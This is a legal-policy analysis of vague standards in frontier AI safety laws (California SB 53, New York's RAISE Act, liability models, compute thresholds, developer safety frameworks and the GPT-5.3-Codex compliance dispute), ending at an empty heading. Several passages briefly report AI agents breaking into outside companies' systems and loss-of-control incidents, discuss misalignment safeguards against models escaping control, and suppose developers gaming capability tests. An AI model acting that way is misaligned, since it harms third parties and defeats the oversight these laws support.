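Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State (2025), and legislators strengthened it somewhat. Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk (2026). It drops the deployment ban and a requirement for annual independent audits, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes. The rewritten bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition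 of a "foreseeable and material risk" and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York's wording on causation also changed. One early draft by the New York State Legislature excluded harm inflicted by another person unless the developer had made it "substantially easier or more likely." Later language would have required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The final law replaces both phrases with California's "materially contribute."

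"Probable consequence" might not have been the clearest of these phrases, though it looks that way, because lawyers often use it to mean a foreseeable consequence, which need not be more likely than not. "Substantially easier or more likely" is probably the most practical for a developer, because it depends on how much the model adds to an attacker's chances, which capability evaluations can at least begin to measure.

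New York replaced "unreasonable" with "material," a standard with less internal logic. A developer deciding whether a risk is unreasonable can weigh the benefits of release against the cost of more testing, but "material" provides no basis for that comparison. Misjudging the new term does less damage, though, because it governs documents and reports and no longer determines whether a product can be sold.

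### Liability only for intent or recklessness

A legislature could avoid defining how much care is enough by basing liability on the developer's state of mind instead. Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would have limited a frontier developer's liability for the gravest harms to intentional or reckless conduct. Illinois's current frontier law, SB 315, is closer to California's.

Such a rule gives developers more notice than any alternative. A company that deliberately helped an attacker could not claim surprise. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so a company would have to know about the danger to be liable. A developer that made an honest mistake in a difficult estimate would not be liable.

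But "substantial" and "unjustifiable" describe an amount of risk no more precisely than "material" does. The rule protects a developer that never noticed the risk, but one that did notice it still can't tell how large the risk had to be. In the invented company's case, the verdict might depend on a message an engineer sent two weeks before release. If the message warned that the model could probably attack hospitals, and the managers released the model anyway, a jury might call them reckless. If the engineer had never looked for the risk, the managers would have a strong defence, so a company could again benefit from learning less.

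Causation would also remain in dispute. The families of patients killed in an attack would have to prove that the model helped the attackers and show what people inside the company had known. If the company had only been careless, the families would lose, regardless of how many people died.

### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, whether care can reduce it, and how common and valuable the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but observe that courts are reluctant to add new activities and rarely apply the rule to products that have left the maker's control.

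The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. It would declare by statute that developing, training and releasing frontier models is abnormally dangerous, and would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, including 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. Unlike SB 53, it would let victims add up harms over 12 months, so many smaller incidents could together meet these thresholds. A developer could not defend itself by saying that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

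Nobody would need to decide whether the developer's tests were good enough or whether a 1 in 1,000 risk was too high. This would improve fair notice, because the developer would know that it had to pay if a catastrophe happened, and could choose its own precautions.

The bill's definitions reintroduce some of the difficulty. The bill applies only to a model "capable of causing" harm on a catastrophic scale, so a developer that wants to know in advance whether it is covered must answer much the same question that developers now struggle to answer with capability evaluations. The answer may be obvious after a disaster, but a company needs it earlier, when it is buying insurance.

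The main dispute would be over causation. Suppose attackers use one company's model to plan an intrusion, a second company's model to write the code, and a modified open-weight model to run it. The bill makes every frontier developer in the "chain of development" of the model that caused the harm liable for the whole loss, and lets them divide that loss among themselves afterwards. This works well for a model and others derived from it. It is less clear how the rule would apply to three unrelated models, or which one a court would say had caused the attack. The bill also excludes people whose contributions were too remote to be considered a proximate cause. Judges use the doctrine of proximate cause to decide when a consequence is too distant or too strange for a defendant to be liable for it.

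The bill also retains a foreseeability standard for developers that publish their model's weights, making them strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of release. It does not use those words for other models. Read literally, the bill could therefore treat a company that gives up control of its model more leniently than one that keeps control.

The Attorney General could also seek up to $5 million in penalties per violation, with no cap where the harm involved critical infrastructure. But the strict liability section makes developers pay for harm and forbids no conduct, so it is hard to say what would violate it. A state that added penalties to strict liability would need to explain what conduct it was punishing, or it would recreate the fair notice problem that strict liability is supposed to avoid.

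Neither negligence nor strict liability works well for the largest disasters. A company worth $5 billion that causes $100 billion in harm can pay at most a twentieth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability they consider enormous, that victims may never learn an AI model was involved, and that most cases settle before producing a precedent. For these reasons, they would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one.

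### Using a breach of SB 53 to prove negligence

Because SB 53 does not displace existing remedies, its duties could matter in a lawsuit over harm. In general, if a defendant broke a statute meant to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred, courts treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Under California's Evidence Code, a court presumes negligence if the victim shows that the violation caused the injury and that the statute was designed to prevent that kind of event and protect people like the victim. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

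Suppose the invented company's framework promised a hacking test before every release, the company skipped the test, and a cyberattack then killed 60 hospital patients. The families could argue that skipping the test violated SB 53, that the test would have revealed the danger in time, and that a mass-casualty cyberattack is one of the harms listed in the act. The company would reply that SB 53 is a transparency law, meant to inform the state and the public, and that only the Attorney General can enforce this part of it. The families have a good argument based on the text, because the act requires a large developer to follow its framework as well as publish it, but the result is far from certain.

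A paperwork violation would help the families much less. If the company had run the test and taken sensible precautions but sent its quarterly summary six weeks late, they would struggle to show that an earlier summary would have saved anyone.

A violation that depended on the words "material risk" would be harder still for the families to use. They would first have to prove that the risk was material, and the company could try to rebut the presumption by showing that it had interpreted an unclear term sensibly. The families would often find it simpler to argue, without relying on the statute, that a careful developer would have run the test. New York's law is less helpful to victims on this point because it creates no private right to sue over violations and expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible, although it also preserves existing remedies.

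Industry practice can also help define reasonable care, even without a statute. Courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, may therefore already carry legal weight. For example, if four of five leading developers tested their models for autonomous hacking before release, the fifth would have to explain to a jury why it did not.

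A developer also cannot excuse its own carelessness by pointing to everyone else's. In a 1932 case, also decided by Learned Hand, tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Most tugs had no such radios, but Kierans and colleagues note that the court compared the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a reasonable AI company might have run a cheap test even if no other company runs it. Full compliance with SB 53 would not be enough to protect the invented company either, because van der Merwe and colleagues say courts usually treat obeying regulations as the least that reasonable care requires.

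## Precise rules and flexible standards compared

Courts can leave "reasonable care" undefined partly because accidents are common, and each new case makes its meaning a little clearer. A legislature can instead decide in advance what the law requires. The legal economist Louis Kaplow gave the best-known account of when this is worthwhile. His *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two kinds of law by when their content is decided. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, because lawmakers decide what speed is safe before anyone drives. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a judge decides afterwards what counts as excessive, and each driver has to predict that decision.

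### When a rule is worth writing

Kaplow argues that rules take more work to write than standards but less work to obey and enforce. Lawmakers can study the question once and set a speed limit, whereas drivers and judges have to work out what a standard requires every time they apply it. A rule is therefore usually better for conduct that happens often and in much the same form. People are also more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires.

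Frontier AI has few developers, which favours a standard. Suppose, for illustration, that California would have to spend $10 million to study catastrophic risk well enough to write a detailed rule, and that the rule would save $200,000 in legal advice and litigation for each model. The rule would pay for itself after 50 models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above SB 53's computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. On these figures, the rule would save roughly $6 million by 2027, less than it cost, and more than $40 million by 2030 if it lasted that long. If the state had to redo the study every year, it would need 50 new models a year to break even.

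The choice between a rule and a standard depends on how often people have to make the decision the law governs, so the rarity of catastrophes is not in itself a reason to prefer a standard. Ten large developers reporting every quarter, for example, would send the state 40 summaries a year even if no catastrophe occurred.

A standard becomes clearer as courts decide cases under it, until the precedents work almost like a rule. If hardly any cases arise under SB 53, "material risk" could be as unclear in 2036 as it is now. Kaplow favors standards for unusual situations because they save lawmakers the work of writing rules that few people will need, but that is less reassuring to someone who has to obey the standard in the meantime.

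Rapid change is the best reason to prefer a standard for AI. A rule written in 2025 reflects only what lawmakers knew then, while a judge applying a standard in 2029 can use what people have learned since. But that knowledge helps the judge more than the developer. If researchers discover in 2028 that a certain ability is dangerous, a court can consider this when deciding who should pay for an attack, but the discovery comes too late to guide a company that released its model in 2026.

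Kaplow also treated the amount of detail in a law as a separate question from whether it is a rule or a standard. People often blame rules for covering the wrong cases when the problem is that the rule is too simple. A legislature could write a complicated rule, such as a table of tests and passing scores, or a standard with a long list of things to consider. SB 53 combines a very simple rule about who is covered, based on one computing threshold, with a one-word standard for probability, "material."

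### How an unclear standard changes behaviour

Business groups usually warn that vague laws make companies too cautious. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell 1985), a Federal Trade Commission working paper, showed that such laws can also make them too careless. Calfee and Craswell had discussed the legal applications in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984), and they returned to the subject in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

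In their model, a company chooses how much risk to impose on other people. It doesn't know how much risk a court will allow, but it knows that riskier conduct is more likely to make it liable. If the company might escape paying for the harm it causes, it has too little reason to be careful. But extra care also improves its chance of paying nothing, which can make care worth more to the company than to society.

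Suppose the invented company can release its model without testing its hacking ability, run a two-week test and fix what it finds, or run a six-week test. The short test costs $5 million and the long one $8 million, including lost sales. Without a test, the chance of a billion-dollar attack is 1.6 percent, so the expected harm is $16 million. The short test reduces the expected harm to $10 million and the long one to $8 million. The company pays for all the harm if a court finds it careless.

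With "mild doubt" about the standard, the company expects a court to find it careless 90 percent of the time if it runs no test, 50 percent if it runs the short test and 10 percent if it runs the long test. With "severe doubt," the figures are 55, 50 and 45 percent. The clear rule requires the two-week test. Dollar amounts are in millions.

| Precaution | Test plus expected harm | Company's cost: clear rule | Company's cost: mild doubt | Company's cost: severe doubt |
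|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 16 | 16 | 14.4 | 8.8 |
| Two-week test | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Six-week test | 16 | 8 | 8.8 | 11.6 |

The two-week test is best for society because it has the lowest total cost, and under a clear rule it is also the cheapest for the company. If the rule is slightly unclear, the company runs the six-week test, because spending another $3 million on testing almost eliminates its liability. If the rule is very unclear, the company runs no test, because it will lose about half the time whatever it does.

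The court is equally likely to accept or reject the two-week test in both uncertain cases, so the doubt is not biased for or against the company. What changes is how much an extra precaution improves its chances. Calfee and Craswell express this by calculating what a company gains from taking slightly more risk than is best for society:

[1 − F(x\*)] L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) L(x\*)

Here x\* is the best level of risk, L is the expected harm and F is the chance of liability. L′ and F′ are the rates at which L and F rise as the company takes more risk. A positive result means the company will take too little care, and a negative one means it will take too much. In the mild case the chance of liability changes quickly with the company's conduct, so the second term is large and the company takes too much care.

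For catastrophic risk, an uncertain standard may be more likely to cause too little care than too much. Calfee and Craswell found that such a standard is most likely to cause carelessness if the best level of risk is close to zero, which is plausible for an attack that kills thousands. The possible readings of "material" also range from one chance in a million to more than one in two, so if a law made companies pay for harm whenever they had taken a material risk, they might face something closer to severe doubt than to mild doubt.

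SB 53's penalties work differently because the maximum does not rise with the harm. A company that expects at most one $1 million penalty would not spend $5 million on a test to avoid it, even if the law plainly required the test. But it would have reason to file a summary that costs $50,000 to write if filing cut the chance of that penalty by more than five percentage points. The act's vagueness is therefore more likely to produce unnecessary reports than unnecessary safety measures, unless companies also fear lawsuits or bad publicity.

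In the model, overcaution disappears if a careless company has to pay only for the harm that proper care would have prevented. Overcaution gets worse if companies are risk-averse, as a small developer may be if one lost case could bankrupt it.

### What the computing threshold catches and misses

The threshold of 10^26 operations avoids most of this uncertainty, since a company can add up the computing it used. The Biden administration introduced the figure in a 2023 executive order, before any model on the market had reached it. According to the Center for Data Innovation, xAI's Grok 3 became the first to reach it in February 2025. New York and Illinois use the same figure as California. In July 2026, Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reported that only a handful of models exceeded it.

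Some very capable models fall far below the threshold of 10^26 operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba's QwQ-32B among the noteworthy frontier models of March 2025. It has about 32 billion weights, and training usually takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). A model of that size would therefore need about 520 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, but open models of the period typically trained on fewer than 40 trillion.

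Better methods will make this problem worse. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the threshold's clarity but points out that the efficiency of AI algorithms has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a developer in mid-2030 could use a tenth of the computing to match a model that was exactly at the threshold when SB 53 took effect. Developers can also shrink a large model or distil it into a smaller one. And the threshold counts only the computing used in training, while newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question.

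The Center for Data Innovation is equally worried about covering large models that are harmless. It calls the cost of covering them a "compliance tax" and says that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. But under SB 53 that cost is fairly low, because the heavier duties apply only to large developers and a company whose models are harmless can say so in its framework. If the threshold misses a dangerous model, the state may learn nothing about it. For a law that mainly requires disclosure, setting the threshold too low is therefore a less serious mistake than setting it too high.

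The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, but a developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Most companies can tell from the number whether the presumption applies to them, and only disputed cases need a judgment about capability. A similar rule in California would need an agency to make that judgment, and the state has not given any agency that job.

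Other measures also have gaps. New York's original law covered distilled models too, but lawmakers dropped that provision in March 2026 to match California's wording. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal bill, would require safety frameworks from any company that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the past three years. An auditor can check that figure, and a company could not avoid the requirement by making its models smaller. But the bill would not cover a laboratory that built a dangerous model cheaply.

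### How California can revise the threshold

Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised policymakers to plan for replacing the measure as well as updating the number. SB 1047 would have allowed both changes by regulation. It would have required the Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model every year from 2027, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only advise the Legislature. In August 2026, four months before the department's first report was due, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed none as filed.

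The department's instructions may lead it to move the threshold in the wrong direction. Under the review clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the definition should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development." As leading developers use more computing, following that instruction would usually mean raising the threshold. But a model that could help someone make a nerve agent in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2030, when it may be years behind the frontier and much cheaper to copy. If the department raised the threshold, the law would stop covering new models with the abilities that worried lawmakers. If the aim is to cover dangerous models, improving efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold.

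The Center for Data Innovation recommends that Congress have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would fit the risk better but be harder to apply. Before a training run starts, a company knows roughly how much computing it will take, but the company may not know what the model can do until months later. The Trump administration went further in an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for frontier models. The order sets no computing figure and, Mondaq reported, leaves the threshold to the director of the National Security Agency.

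### Why lawmakers might leave the wording open

Lawmakers can't list hazards that nobody has discovered. A broad standard lets them act early without settling every detail, which eases what Ziosi and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma" of acting too soon or too late. AEI's comparison of the three state laws similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

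A fixed definition can leave out serious incidents. SB 53's list of reportable incidents mostly did not cover the break-ins of summer 2026, when AI agents got into outside companies' computers. Advocates of stricter regulation wanted a lower threshold for reporting, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On September 18, Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents." Legislators cannot introduce a bill based on the agencies' recommendations until December 7, nearly five months after the Hugging Face attack. If the act had required companies to report any serious loss of control, the Attorney General could have demanded a report in July.

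Companies can also design their products around a fixed test. Suppose a law treated a model as dangerous if it could solve at least 40 of 50 published hacking exercises. A developer could train its model to refuse those exercises, or release a model that solved 39. A judge applying a broad standard could consider what else the model could do.

These arguments support SB 53 less than its supporters might expect, because it is flexible about the probability of harm but has a closed list of the kinds of model behaviour that count. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers also covers harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not. If a new kind of model caused a financial crash by lawfully persuading millions of people to sell their shares, even a generous reading of "material" would not bring this within the definition.

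The best objection to open wording is that somebody has to keep interpreting it. Negligence law adapts because judges hear new cases, and workplace safety law adapts because inspectors issue citations. Under SB 53, developers do most of the interpreting, and they have an interest in concluding that a risk is not material. A precise rule can also adapt if an agency has the power to change it. The European Commission can revise the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act without new legislation, and the Act mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so.

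Legislatures can move quickly once they know what is wrong with a law. On September 10, 2026, six months after the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of California's children's design code, Newsom signed a replacement that Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes as similar but stricter. But it is much harder for legislatures to anticipate an AI hazard before the first incident.

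### Why developers might prefer precision

Vague wording can discourage the research that would make AI risks easier to measure. Suppose a safety team wants to test whether a model can design a new pathogen. If the result is ambiguous, the company will have to decide whether it has found a material risk, and an investigator may later read its emails about the decision, so a cautious lawyer might advise against the study. With a precise rule, the company would know in advance which results it had to report, and could investigate other results without worrying about that duty.

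Interpreting a vague law also costs smaller companies a larger share of their revenue. Two million dollars a year for legal advice on "material risk" is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold, but 0.004 percent for one with revenue of $50 billion. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article on uncertain legal standards, finds that companies tend to comply more when there is less uncertainty, but that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. Companies that can afford experienced lawyers may learn the minimum the state will accept, while others have to guess.

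Unclear wording also lets officials treat similar companies differently. California elects its Attorney General, who might find it easier to pursue an unpopular company than one with many employees in the state. If the law doesn't say how much risk is material, the unpopular company would have trouble proving that its rival had done the same thing. The constitutional rule against arbitrary enforcement prohibits only the worst cases.

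Legal uncertainty can hurt even large companies. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, by Baker and Raskolnikov, finds that uncertainty makes companies worse off if more serious violations bring higher penalties, as they do under SB 53. In a draft of the article, they say this explains why sophisticated corporations lobby for clearer rules and will even accept less favourable ones.

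OpenAI may be an example. In August 2026 it asked California to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security controls and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would add to OpenAI's duties, but engineers can recognise such conduct more easily than a "materially increased catastrophic risk." The company had other reasons to support stronger rules that month, after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

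The main weakness in the case for precision is that uncertainty about the law may be a small part of the problem. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, distinguishes legal uncertainty from uncertainty about the facts and about how the law applies to them, and argues that people worry too much about legal uncertainty. Even if SB 53 defined a material risk as anything above 1 in 1,000 a year, a developer whose estimates of a risk fell on both sides of that figure still would not know whether the risk was material.

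Precise rules don't guarantee equal treatment, either. If most drivers on a road exceed the speed limit, the police can still choose whom to stop. Large companies can afford to help write technical rules, and may get tests that suit their own models. Business groups also complain about unclear wording in laws on different subjects. CalChamber objected in 2026 to "undefined standards" in a bill limiting employers' use of automated decisions about discipline and dismissal, but Newsom signed it. Such a complaint may be right in a particular case, but by itself it is weak evidence that a law is unworkable.

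Lawmakers could make SB 53 more precise without choosing a probability. Ball's draft bill argues that negligence law suits AI better than static regulation, and it defines catastrophic risk in much the same words as California does. But the bill's list of critical safety incidents includes the first time a model reaches a dangerous threshold in its developer's own framework. If SB 53 required a report whenever that happened, the invented company would have to report its model's hacking ability once a test showed it had reached the threshold, whatever the chance of an attack. The company would still choose the threshold, though, and could avoid ever having to make such a report by setting it high enough.

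## Safety frameworks written by developers, and enforcement so far

Under SB 53, a developer can set its own danger threshold very high, but it must at least follow the framework it publishes. This form of notice is unusual because the company writes the standard that the state enforces against it. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the law leaves this task to companies because they hold much of the technical expertise, and count the level of detail in these frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

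A developer's safety framework gives it fair notice only if the developer can tell what would violate it. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observed that what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework "remains legally unclear." The first public dispute over that question began within six weeks of the law taking effect.

### Legal documents and voluntary ones

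Anthropic and OpenAI each have two safety documents. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that can go beyond the law or differ from it. The third version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect that February and still describes itself as voluntary.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under SB 53 and that the better-known *Preparedness Framework* (2025) may define catastrophic risk differently. The *Preparedness Framework* focuses on "severe harm," meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would be far above the statute's threshold but below the *Preparedness Framework*'s, though the company says its safeguards also address smaller harms.

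Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legal document lets a company try out ambitious commitments without risking a fine for each one it misses. But the state may be unable to enforce the promises the public knows best. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk still applies outside the legal document, so a company could face a penalty for falsely claiming to follow its voluntary policy.

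### Where companies draw the line

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 developers with published safety policies and listed capability thresholds among the features the policies share. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer says it will take a new precaution.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets." OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must stop developing it until the company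 has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. These levels describe in qualitative terms how a model could give attackers "uplift" or carry out dangerous actions itself, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Google identifies them through "ongoing analysis," which its framework does not explain in detail. Meta's framework has three levels, according to the same comparison. Meta may release a model that gives no significant uplift towards a catastrophe, must hold back one that does, and must stop developing one that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

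Words such as "meaningful," "significant" and "reasonably hardened" are about as vague as the statute's "materially contribute." These thresholds don't state a probability of harm either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers' frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

The thresholds are easier to apply than the statute, however, because they depend only on what the model can do, not on how many people will try to misuse it. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 also gives its staff a baseline that won't shift as other companies release better models.

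The word "uniquely" in Meta's framework could make its top threshold narrower than SB 53's. If three companies' models could all guide the same attack, arguably none of them would uniquely enable it. A developer could not make that argument under SB 53, because the statute's exclusion for publicly available information does not count information from other foundation models as publicly available.

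Companies can write more exact thresholds when the subject allows it. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is whether a model produces a generational advance in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. People could dispute what counts as a generation, but they could check the rest by measuring how long the progress took.

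OpenAI is less exact about what it must do once a model crosses a threshold. Its High standard calls for safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called this standard "super vague" because that would be the right response at any level of danger. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The change must not "meaningfully" increase overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and stay more protective than the competitor.

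The Governance Framework has the same weakness, though its language is more legal. Its definition of systemic risk includes "foreseeable and material risks," a phrase taken from SB 53, but the framework barely explains what OpenAI thinks "material" means. It also bars deployment if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels."

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its safety report, says it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The model succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attack scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but treated it as High as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

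For a model at that level, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) before "large-scale internal deployment." The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place and had therefore broken a promise that SB 53 made binding. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

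OpenAI had already given its interpretation in the system card, where it said it had recently realised that the framework's wording "is ambiguous." It said it meant to require these safeguards only if High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

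The critics' reading is more natural. The framework's table uses the phrase "in conjunction with" in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the required safeguards contains no such condition. OpenAI could answer that the safeguards exist to deal with that risk, and that a model unable to act alone for long is unlikely to escape control. A separate table also gives OpenAI's reading some support, because it lists a misalignment report as the response to long-range autonomy in a model that is already High.

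But the framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that can show OpenAI has adequate protection against a misaligned model. This suggests that the company should argue that a model lacks autonomy in a formal safeguards report, which its internal Safety Advisory Group would review, rather than use the lack of autonomy as a reason to skip the report.

OpenAI's reading also depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex has long-range autonomy. The company acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. US government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and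 carrying out multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own interpretation.

OpenAI also conceded in the system card that it monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. Even if the critics are right about the text, OpenAI could argue that its internal use was not "large-scale," a term the table does not quantify.

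A simpler defence for OpenAI might be that the critics relied on the wrong document. The Governance Framework's section on safety measures does not repeat the disputed promise. If that document was already OpenAI's SB 53 framework in February, the state would have to rely on the ban on misleading statements. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no SB 53 case over the release appears to have followed.

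### Whether a company can call its own words vague

If a company calls its own safety framework vague, critics can reply that the company wrote it. OpenAI could have chosen clearer words, and it can amend them whenever it likes. Courts similarly interpret an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model.

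A developer that wrote its own safety framework has a weaker complaint about fair notice, but it can still have one. It knows what it meant by its promise but may not know how the Attorney General will read it. If OpenAI intended the narrower meaning, it had no notice of the rule its critics want the state to enforce. A judge would probably still hold the company to what a reasonable reader would understand, because developers publish frameworks so that outsiders can rely on them.

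The reply fails when a company has copied the statute. OpenAI's document, for example, takes the phrase "foreseeable and material" from the Legislature. A developer accused of mishandling a material risk could challenge that phrase as vague, much as if it had never written a framework.

Having a company write the promise also does not limit the discretion of the official who enforces it. "Sufficiently minimize" gives the Attorney General no more guidance than "material" does, so the concern about arbitrary enforcement in *Kolender* remains. In practice, though, vague wording is more likely to hurt the state, which has to prove the violation. OpenAI uses a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. To show that the company broke a promise to make such a judgment, the state might have to prove that it never made one or did not make it honestly.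 A promise to run a named test before each release is easier to enforce, because the state only needs to find out whether the company ran the test.

### Good faith and honest mistakes

SB 53's good-faith exception protects false statements about a framework if they were both honest and reasonable, but it does not excuse a failure to follow the framework. In the Codex dispute, the exception might protect OpenAI's public claim that it had complied, because the company explained its interpretation when it released the model. If a court adopted the critics' reading, the missing safeguards would still be a violation, although an honest mistake might bring a smaller penalty.

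The exception suits forecasts well. A developer that carefully estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack at 1 in 10,000, and explains how it got the figure, should not be liable for a false statement just because an attack happens. Without this protection, developers would have good reason not to publish estimates.

The exception is harder to apply when different people in a company know different things. Suppose the invented company's press office announces that staff watch every test of its hacking model. The press officers believe this, but the engineers know that staff watch only a third of the tests. The exception does not specify whose knowledge counts, so a court would have to decide whether the announcement was honest and reasonable.

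### The incentive to promise little

A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. Suppose a company releases 12 models a year and promises a two-week hacking test before each release. If its staff fail to complete one test in 20, it will break the promise an average of 0.6 times a year, exposing it to expected penalties of up to $600,000 a year. If it promises only "appropriate testing," the same failures might never amount to a provable violation.

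Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 allows a large developer to announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The group adds that a company can discard an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new policy. The company would have to justify a material change, but the statute does not say how good the justification must be. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, similarly described the law's minimum as adopting a safety plan of the company's choice, being honest about it, and changing it when necessary instead of violating it.

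Customers and investors might punish a company for an empty framework, but they cannot easily tell whether a detailed one is genuine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that outside assessments of compliance remain limited, partly because little information is public. This difficulty also weakens the approach Ziosi and colleagues describe, in which public bodies check companies' claims. When the acceptable level of risk is unspecified, an official can check whether a company ran a test, but not whether it reduced the risk enough.

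Some pressures encourage companies to be more specific. OpenAI uses its Governance Framework as the public summary of its safety framework under the European Union's code of practice, which requires frameworks to meet specified criteria for managing risk. Details that a company includes for European regulators could therefore become enforceable in California. Precise promises can also protect a company. If the invented company ran every test it had promised, it would have a good answer to the Attorney General, whereas if it had promised "sufficient" testing, the two could dispute what was sufficient.

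### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

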